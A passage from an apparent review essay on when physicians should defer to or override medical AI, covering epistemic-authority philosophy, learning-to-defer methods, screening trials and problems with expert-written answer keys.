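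In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people in that study were describing someone else's illness. One turned "the worst headache" of a person's life into a bad headache, a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make. They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but made worse ones themselves.

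The Zeltzer study is better evidence than a simulation because the AI gathered the facts from patients itself. But physicians who had access to a recommendation may not have read it, so the result could partly reflect doctors working without the AI rather than considering its advice and overruling it. Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to build an accurate picture of a case from messy information. He still disagrees about how much physicians contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, and whether patients will continue to value that contribution.

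Sumant Ranji, another physician, objects that better scores may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it does not show what AI would have achieved alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patient outcomes.

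The essay does cite one randomized trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. This answers part of Ranji's objection, but only for a narrow task with a clear target. The trial also did not test what happens when physicians correct the AI.

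### When the correct answer depends on the patient

In the eardrum study, an override was wrong if it did not match the diagnosis in the answer key. Treatment decisions are harder to judge. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman (Rodman also worked on the 70-physician trial) argue that patients often have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that differ from those of the clinical trials behind the guidelines. Departing from the technically correct answer, they write, "is often good medicine, and someone must answer for that deviation."

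A patient might refuse a treatment that offers a longer life because the side effects would stop them from caring for a relative. If the doctor then chooses another treatment, a study that judges decisions against a guideline would count that choice as a harmful override. This is a good reason to doubt some comparisons of treatment decisions, but a much weaker defence of overriding a diagnosis, because a patient's goals don't affect whether there is fluid behind an eardrum.

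Parsons and Rodman conclude that a doctor must continue to reason about the decision and have a stake in its result. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, raises a broader objection in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* by questioning whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. But doctors could discuss a patient's goals and take responsibility for treatment without the power to overrule a more accurate AI's diagnosis. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's argument is stronger against that power than against keeping a doctor involved in decisions that depend on what the patient wants.

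Doctors might also get better at deciding when to overrule an AI. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered an AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* proposes that some losses in earlier experiments may be due to their design, because people need experience and feedback to make good decisions.

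In the Barrett's study, the AI marked suspicious areas on the video, and the marking sometimes flickered instead of staying steady. When endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, the marking had been steady 82.2% of the time, but when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, it had been steady only 37.5% of the time. This suggests that endoscopists could learn to trust steady markings more than flickering ones, but Roser and colleagues have not tested whether teaching them to do so improves their decisions.

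## When an expert has good reason to defer

An endoscopist who trusts a steady marking more than a flickering one is judging the adviser rather than the diagnosis. Philosophers have long asked how far anyone can do this. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice who cannot assess the subject must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

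Goldman contrasts the novice's position with that of scientists, who can use their own opinions about a subject to judge each other. A relative novice is somewhere in between. A specialist reviewing a more accurate AI has opinions, but they are a poor standard for judging it. If an expert who is right 85% of the time graded an AI against their own answers, even a flawless AI would score 85%. The specialist therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on those answers.

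### Five sources of evidence about an adviser

Goldman lists five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice can judge an argument directly if they can check its premises and see that these support the conclusion. Usually they can't, because most of the premises require expertise to assess. But they may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Specialists have an advantage over Goldman's novice because they can check many of an AI's premises, such as what a blood test means. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are shaky evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Fluency is even weaker evidence from a language model, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. How well an AI answers specific objections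 may be more informative, and some researchers have AI systems debate each other for this reason.

Agreement is easy to overrate. Suppose adviser X supports a claim H, and then adviser Y supports it too. Y's support multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(Y supports H | X supports H, H true) / P(Y supports H | X supports H, H false).

If a second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru with devoted followers. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman also points out that two experts who have never influenced each other may both have learned from the same third person. AI models that learn from similar data are in much the same position.

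Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, which shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Who agrees with the model | Odds multiplied by | Chance the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 90% |
| An equally accurate model with independent errors | 9 | 98.8% |
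| An equally accurate model, error correlation 0.6 | 1.5 | 93.1% |
| An expert who is right 85% of the time, error correlation 0.3 | 1.9 | 94.4% |

The expert's agreement is worth slightly more than the second model's, although the expert is less accurate. This advantage depends on the expert making fairly different mistakes from the first model. At a correlation of 0.41, which Shi and colleagues found between models and groups of online workers, the expert's agreement would be worth about the same as the second model's.

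Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. Similarly, exam results and regulatory approval can show that an AI meets a standard that experts recognize, but they are weaker evidence that it surpasses those experts. They also apply only to the version tested, which the developer may since have replaced.

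Goldman illustrates the effect of interests and biases with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange (2025) suggests in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI advisers may have fewer conflicts of interest than human ones because they face no social or economic pressure. But the companies that build and test them do face that pressure, and specialists benefit from the finding that AI still needs them. A bias shared across a whole field is harder to detect, because colleagues who share it will confirm each other's views. An AI that learned from the field's records may have the same bias, and a specialist trained in that field is badly placed to notice.

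Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can check them because answers that once required expertise can later become obvious to anyone. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis in a similar way. Track records are also easier to obtain for AI than for people. A juror cannot investigate how often an expert witness has been right, but a hospital can test a program on thousands of past cases.

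A good track record is most impressive when guessing would rarely succeed. Goldman gives the example of landing a spacecraft on the moon, where almost every possible series of steps would fail. A high score on a yes-or-no question can mean much less. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

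A specialist who has good evidence that an AI is more accurate must still decide what to do with their own view of the case. On the preemption view, they should set it aside. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim instead of adding to them. The person must first judge conscientiously that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. According to a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, an authority can be an object or a strategy, so it could be an AI. The gap in accuracy should also be substantial. Jäger (2022), in a chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, says we would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

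The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you make up your own mind, then give extra weight to the authority's answer whenever the two of you disagree. You make mistakes at the authority's rate in the cases where you end up following it, but at your own, higher rate when you still follow your own judgment. You can do as well as the authority only if you always follow it.

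Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if their choices are unrelated to the flashes.

The main objection is that preemption leaves people unable to reject an authority's obvious mistakes. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, answers that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills. A patient who uses that knowledge to reject the doctor's authority is still weighing evidence, which preemption is supposed to rule out.

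Lackey also argues that instead of always following the authority, people would do better to make an exception when they are certain it is wrong. That depends on how reliable their certainty is. In the earlier example of an expert who was 99% sure in 500 cases, the AI was right even more often in those cases, so an exception for near-certainty would have made the results worse. Lackey's exception helps when a person knows something that makes them more accurate than the authority in the cases they single out. Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

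Lackey defends the total-evidence view, on which an expert's opinion is strong evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows, as jurors weigh expert testimony. The main objection is that this leads people to count evidence twice. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines a pupil who learns from her teacher that Einstein rejected the ordinary idea of two events happening at the same time. Einstein had already taken everyday experience into account, so if the pupil weighs her own experience against his conclusion, she counts it twice and probably reaches a worse judgement than his.

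Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would avoid this by giving no further weight to evidence that the expert had already used properly, just as they would ignore the guru's thousandth follower. People find that hard. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own evidence when they were not. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, an earlier paper by Lackey, concludes that people should not make it a general policy either to add an authority's reasons to their own or to replace their own reasons with the authority's.

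### Deferring by default

Lange argues that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. An AI may not give a doctor any reasons to replace their own. And because it succeeds so often, people may assume that its output already accounts for whatever they know.

Lange proposes a version of the total-evidence view in which people defer to a reliable AI by default. They should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

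- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Under the third condition, a reviewer who is clearly less accurate than the AI cannot rely on disagreement alone, so one of the other conditions would have to apply. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the requirements for this kind of authority, though well-tested programs for reading particular medical images come close.

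Lange presents the account as an alternative to preemption, but in practice it differs little from Grundmann's version of preemption. Grundmann holds that an expert's judgement displaces only reasons from the expert's own field, and only if there is no reason to think the expert has failed to consider them. New evidence still counts under both accounts.

### A sign missing from the record

Suppose an AI that reads patients' records is right 95% of the time when it rules out a stroke. It rules one out for a confused elderly patient, but the doctor then notices that one side of the patient's face droops, which isn't in the record. If such a droop is 40 times as likely when the AI is wrong to rule out a stroke as when it is right, then by the formula given earlier, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5% to 68%.

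If the droop had been in the record and the AI had given it proper weight, the chance of a stroke would have stayed at 5%. A vaguer sign would also raise the chance less. If the doctor noticed only that the patient looked unwell, and this was three times as likely when the AI was wrong, the chance would be 14%. The AI would probably still be right, but the patient should have a brain scan.

On a strict reading, Zagzebski's view requires the doctor to set aside the droop along with every other reason, unless the doctor decides that the AI is no authority on a patient whose face it has not seen. Grundmann, Lackey and Lange would all let the doctor use the droop, but they disagree more about the rest of the record. Grundmann would not have the doctor weigh the blood tests again, because the AI has already considered them. Lackey's view allows the doctor to do so, which risks counting them twice.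 The 68% figure follows Grundmann's method, starting from the AI's reliability and adding only the droop, which the AI did not know about.

This method is less reliable when a new fact changes what earlier ones mean. An irregular pulse that seemed unimportant may matter a great deal once the doctor has seen the droop. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking it to reassess the case. The doctor should enter the droop but not their suspicion of a stroke, because in the trial with 70 physicians the AI's opinion sometimes shifted towards the doctor's.

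Lange's condition about independent reasons is also easy to abuse. An endoscopist who rejects an AI's advice because it "did not feel right" could claim to have noticed something the AI had not considered. A stricter rule would require the doctor to name a specific fact and confirm that the AI did not receive it. Doctors can do this even if they are much worse than the AI at diagnosis, but they would have to ignore some sound hunches that they cannot put into words.

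### Sorting tasks into four zones

A doctor can look for missing facts with each patient, but a hospital has to decide in advance who should normally have the final say on each type of task. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose a framework that sorts tasks into four zones based on how accurate people and AI are relative to each other and how much their errors differ. The zones are human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

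The two dominant zones suit tasks where one side is clearly more accurate and the other can correct few of its errors. In their *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and colleagues in effect argue that more of medicine will become AI-dominant. Hybrid review and disagreement resolution make more sense when each side can catch errors the other misses.

Accuracy figures alone don't show which of these zones a task belongs in. Experts who are right 85% of the time might be able to correct all the errors of an AI that is right 95% of the time, or none of them, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. To measure the overlap, a hospital has to give the experts and the AI the same cases, without either seeing the other's answers, and count how often both are right, only one is right, or neither is.

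Estimating how often the expert alone is right takes many cases. If the expert alone is right in 4.25% of cases, a test of 100 cases would include about four examples, but chance could easily make that one or eight. With 1,000 cases, the estimate would usually fall between 3% and 5.5%.

The hospital also needs separate results for different kinds of patient. Suppose the AI is right for 97% of 900 ordinary patients and 77% of 100 unusual ones, while experts are right 85% of the time in both groups. The AI's overall accuracy is 95%, so the task looks AI-dominant, but the experts are more accurate on the unusual patients. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a team's good average can also hide such failures.

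Even complete results from testing experts and the AI separately do not show how they perform together, because seeing the AI's answer can change the expert's. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of an article by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), recommends testing whether the pair performs better than human reasoning alone. For a task that might be AI-dominant, the hospital also has to compare the pair with the AI alone. If it plans to resolve disagreements with a further test or a panel, it should measure that step's accuracy on the disputed cases.

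Ferrario and colleagues add that the size of any gain matters, and so do the time and effort it takes. An improvement of half a percentage point may not justify having a specialist review every case. They also note that researchers know little about whether such gains last when the AI is updated or people change how they use it, so a task's place in the framework may change.

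## Sending only some cases to a human expert

If experts are more accurate than an AI on unusual patients but less accurate on ordinary ones, a hospital could let the AI decide the ordinary cases and send only the unusual ones to an expert. Passing a case to a human in this way is called deferral. The expert usually decides without seeing an AI answer, which might mislead them. Choosing which cases to send is difficult because it must be done before anyone knows what the expert would say. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a system to make that choice, a method they called learning to defer.

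### How a system learns to defer

The system has two parts. A model *f* predicts an answer from the data on a case, *x*. A second function, *r*, decides whether that answer stands (*r* = 0) or the case goes to the expert (*r* = 1). To train them, developers need past cases with the data, the correct answer *Y* and the expert's answer *M*. They train both parts to reduce the errors of the whole system, which are the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest:

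P(*r* = 0 and *f* ≠ *Y*) + P(*r* = 1 and *M* ≠ *Y*).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the ideal rule is to defer when

P(*M* = *Y* | *x*) ≥ max<sub>*y*</sub> P(*Y* = *y* | *x*).

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on a case with these data. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer is correct, the best any model could do with the same data. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines how a human could beat that. The human needs information that is not in *x*, the knowledge edge described earlier. Real models fall short of the best possible one, so an expert can also do better on cases the model has learned poorly.

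Training works by small adjustments, but an error count changes in jumps, so Mozannar and Sontag minimize a substitute for it. Their model gives a score to each possible answer and one more to deferring, written ⊥. It then converts the scores into shares, *p*, that add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

−log *p*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) − 1[*m* = *y*] log *p*<sub>⊥</sub>(*x*),

where *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the expert's, and 1[*m* = *y*] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is large when the model gives the correct answer a small share. The second is large when the model gives deferring a small share on a case that the expert got right. If the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the model can reduce its loss only by favouring the correct answer. After training, the system defers whenever deferring has the largest share.

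Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no case, the likelier answer is correct 70% of the time and the expert is right 85% of the time. With enough data and a flexible enough model, deferring ends up with a share of 0.85/1.85, or 46%, compared with 38% for the likelier answer and 16% for the other. The system therefore defers, as the ideal rule requires. A more restricted model isn't guaranteed to follow that rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that minimizing this loss can then fail to find a combination of model and deferral rule that makes no errors, even when one exists.

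A simpler method is to train the model alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that a model trained this way cannot adapt to the expert. A model too simple to learn every kind of case should concentrate on the kinds that the expert gets wrong. In one of their tests, with only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the jointly trained system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the simpler method. But a jointly trained model may be weak wherever its expert is strong, so it could do badly if that expert left.

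### Why being unsure is not enough

Researchers have studied systems that decline to answer since the 1950s. In this older approach, called rejection learning, every declined case carries the same fixed penalty, so the system declines whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Madras and colleagues show that rejection learning and learning to defer are equivalent only if the human does equally well on every case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

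The following example shows what deferral can gain.

| | Share of cases | AI is right | Expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 70% | 85% |

The AI alone is right 95.2% of the time and the expert alone 89.5%. If the AI decides the ordinary cases and the expert decides the hard ones, accuracy rises to 96.7%, or 15 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the AI makes alone, even though the expert is less accurate overall. If the expert were right on only 60% of the hard cases, sending them to the expert would reduce accuracy to 94.2%, although the AI would be just as unsure about them.

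The gain is the share of cases sent multiplied by the expert's lead over the AI on those cases, here 10% × 15 points = 1.5 points. It shrinks as the AI improves on the hard cases.

| AI's accuracy on hard cases | AI alone | Expert decides hard cases | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 points |
| 80% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 0.5 points |
| 85% | 96.7% | 96.7% | none |
| 90% | 97.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 points |

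In the last row, the AI is still less sure about the hard cases than about the ordinary ones. A hospital that kept sending the hard cases to the expert for that reason would make its results worse.

These figures also hold only if the system can recognize a hard case. Sending a hard case to the expert prevents 0.15 errors on average, while sending an ordinary one adds 0.08. Deferral therefore reduces errors only if more than about 35% of the cases sent are hard.

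Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested the simpler method on a program that flags abusive tweets. The program wrongly flagged harmless tweets 22.6 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for the simulated human expert, but 44.9 points for the two together. Developers therefore have to measure the fairness of the combined system, not just of its parts.

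### Screening programmes that divide the work

The largest trial of this kind in medicine is MASAI, in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's cancer risk from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and those scored 10 had two readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

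Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
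| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did.

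The improvement in detection is clearer, but its value to patients is uncertain. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 77, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them sooner may have helped some women, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

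MASAI used triage, not deferral, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI decided only which ones got a second reading. It chose the women it rated most likely to have cancer, who were not necessarily the cases where it was least sure or where a second radiologist would help most. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the AI's markings on the mammograms.

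Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist is closer to deferral. According to *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, a product with European certification called ChestLink detects 99.9% of abnormal X-rays and reports 36.4% of the normal ones by itself. If half of a hospital's X-rays were normal, ChestLink would take over about 18% of the reading and wrongly clear about one X-ray in every 2,000.

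ChestLink decides some cases and leaves the rest to people, so it fits the basic definition of deferral. But the commentary doesn't mention any comparison with how well a radiologist would read each image, so the software seems to follow the older approach of declining cases when its confidence is low. That may be adequate if the AI is almost never wrong about the cases it keeps. The commentary supports this kind of autonomy for simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks, but not for complex diagnoses or treatment decisions.

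### Errors that never reach the expert

In the worked example, the expert makes 15 of the 33 errors that remain in every 1,000 cases. The AI makes the other 18 on ordinary cases, which no person reviews.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that checks whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contain an animal. The system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, less than 1%. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. If these percentages are simple shares of the images, it made about 3,300 errors on the images it kept and would have made about 550 on those it deferred, so roughly six out of seven errors never reached a person. Conservationists might accept this because the system would cut their work from about 302 hours a month to 3, but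 a hospital might not accept a similar share of missed errors.

Errors of this kind are hard to prevent because the rule for deferring uses the same data as the AI. In the earlier stroke example, a deferral rule using the same record as the AI would have had no basis for sending the case to a doctor, so no doctor would have seen the drooping face. Mozannar and Sontag describe the hard part of the problem as finding the cases where an expert's additional information would help, without having that information.

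An organization can also send experts a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident. A 5% sample would catch few errors, since it contains only about 5% of them, but it would show how common they are.

### How people handle the cases they receive

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral from answers people gave in the past, when they worked through all the cases without AI. Bondi and colleagues chose their deferral rule this way, using labels from volunteers who were individually right about 96% of the time. They then showed 80 of the deferred images to each of 198 people recruited online, who were right only 58.4% of the time without information from the AI.

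Part of the drop occurred because the researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without seeing the AI's answers, people were right on 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Applying these rates to all the deferred images gives an accuracy of about 60%, barely above the AI's 57.7%. The online participants may also have been less skilled than the volunteers. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that many cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, so deferring a case to a person can add little accuracy even when the AI's low confidence is justified.

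Accuracy also depends on what people know about the deferral. It rose to 61.9% when people could see that the AI had deferred but could not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the AI's answer made people less accurate, because they followed its errors more than they benefited from its correct answers.

The same kind of message had a worse effect on clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions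 with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover the conditions that the AI got wrong and a few correct predictions that the researchers included to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

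Deferral prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have assumed that a patient did not have a condition if the AI gave no prediction for it, although they had all confirmed that they understood a missing prediction did not mean this. Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily.

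Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide when the AI should defer, which no real system could do. The harm therefore came from how clinicians reacted, not from a poor choice of cases. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. This suggests that practice might solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

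Neither experiment tested what happens when experts see mostly hard cases for months. If AI clears the normal scans, disease becomes more common among the remaining scans, and the research on rare targets suggests that radiologists would then miss a smaller share of it. But they would also get less practice on routine cases.

### Knowing how good the expert is today

The ideal rule requires an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each kind of case, which takes many expert answers. Suppose a hospital tests the AI and expert in the worked example on 1,000 cases. Only 100 are hard, so even if their errors are independent, the estimate of the expert's 15-point lead on them has a margin of error of about 11 points. Confidence scores are easier to get but, as Shi and colleagues found, are often a poor guide.

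Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of human answers needed by collecting them for only 5,000 images and training a model to guess which of 50,000 other images people would get wrong. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for an average person, but it sent nearly half of the images to people. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists newer methods that collect answers from only some experts on each case or adapt to experts who were not in the training data.

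An expert's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. A case worth sending to an expert early in the morning may therefore not be worth sending a few hours later, so the ideal rule has to use the expert's chance of being right at that moment.

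Mou and colleagues trained systems to follow these changes in accuracy, using patterns from three people who had labelled images. The systems were 0.9 to 3.5 points more accurate than one that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the people's real answers, the gains were similar for two people and too uncertain to confirm for the third. Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern, but feedback on recent answers mattered more when the person departed from it. The researchers also tested the systems on chest X-rays, but with a simulated radiologist whose fatigue they had exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare.

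*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks how much work the expert has already done, and sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases the expert receives. The minimum also helps with a problem Mou and colleagues point out: a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered, because it learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it sends. They suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor staff, and that the AI takes over more cases when it rates the expert as less reliable, leaving less human oversight if the AI is the one at fault.

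The AI changes too, and if an update made it better than the expert on hard cases, a deferral rule that used to help would start to do harm.

### How an AI's silence affects its other advice

Some AI systems advise a person who makes every decision, but give no advice on certain cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people changed their answer to follow it.

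| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstaining made the self-rated experts more willing to follow later advice. Everyone else became less willing, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The quality of the advice cannot explain the difference, because the advice was always sound and the abstentions were random.

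Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, and people who found it less demanding accepted more advice. But the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Abstaining also seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. When self-rated experts started with a wrong answer, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the AI always advised, and rose from 61% to 67% if it sometimes abstained.

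The "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own skills highest, not finance professionals, and their accuracy did not predict how they reacted. Confidence seems to matter more than knowledge here. If professionals react the same way, an AI that gave no advice on some cases might reduce the harmful overrides described earlier. But the AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so the results show that people accepted advice more readily, not that they got better at telling good advice from bad. Withholding advice on some cases could also make confident people more willing to follow an AI when it is wrong.

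## Showing that AI is better when experts write the answer key

A hospital needs to know how often an AI and the experts are right before it can decide which cases the AI should keep. Published accuracy figures, including those behind Emanuel and colleagues' case for leaving doctors out, come from comparing answers with an answer key, the labels that researchers treat as correct. Experts usually write the key, which makes it hard to show that an AI is better than they are. If the key is a panel's consensus, an AI is marked wrong when it notices something the whole panel missed and marked right when it repeats their shared mistake.

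If a panel's answer key is right in 95% of cases on a yes-or-no question, a flawless AI would score only 95%. An expert who is right 90% of the time but makes all of the panel's mistakes would also score 95%, because half of the expert's errors match the key. An AI that is right 97% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's, would score 92.3% and look worse than the expert. A key can also inflate an AI's score, because an AI trained on labels from similar experts may have learned the panel's mistakes, which the key counts as correct.

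### When the key is a majority vote

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If each expert gives the majority's answer with probability *p*, then another expert with the same training can expect to score *p* against that majority. Over *N* cases, the chance of matching the key at least *r* times is

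P(score ≥ *r*) = Σ<sub>*k*=*r*</sub><sup>*N*</sup> C(*N*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *N*. If *p* is 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If *p* is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. A low score may therefore be due to a poor key rather than a poor expert, and when *p* is close to 0.5, an expert does no better than someone guessing at random.

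Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays. As in the collapsed-lung study by Alur and colleagues, five radiologists set the answer key by vote and three others took the test. Several AI models took the same test. The results below are for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The F1 score combines the share of real devices that a reader found with the share of the reader's positive answers that were right.

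| Vote on the key | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.85–0.86 | 90% | 76–77% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.74–0.75 | 67% | 60–62% |

On the 50 disputed X-rays, the models appear to have overtaken the radiologists, with the four models in the study averaging an F1 of about 0.76 against the radiologists' 0.72. But the radiologists still had higher plain accuracy than the two models in the table. F1 doesn't count correct answers that a device is absent, so it favours readers who often say yes. According to the key, 58% of the disputed X-rays showed a device, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score.

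The answer key is also unreliable for the disputed X-rays. If each radiologist sides with the majority 60% of the time, a new panel of five would reach the opposite answer on about a third of them. The models scored no higher on the disputed X-rays than on those where all five radiologists agreed. The gap closed because the radiologists' score fell, as the coin-toss model predicts, not because the models detected something in the difficult images that the radiologists had missed.

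Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several labels for each case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when experts score below about 80%. They would also count a third doctor who settles a disagreement as just one more opinion, because a different doctor might have decided the other way.

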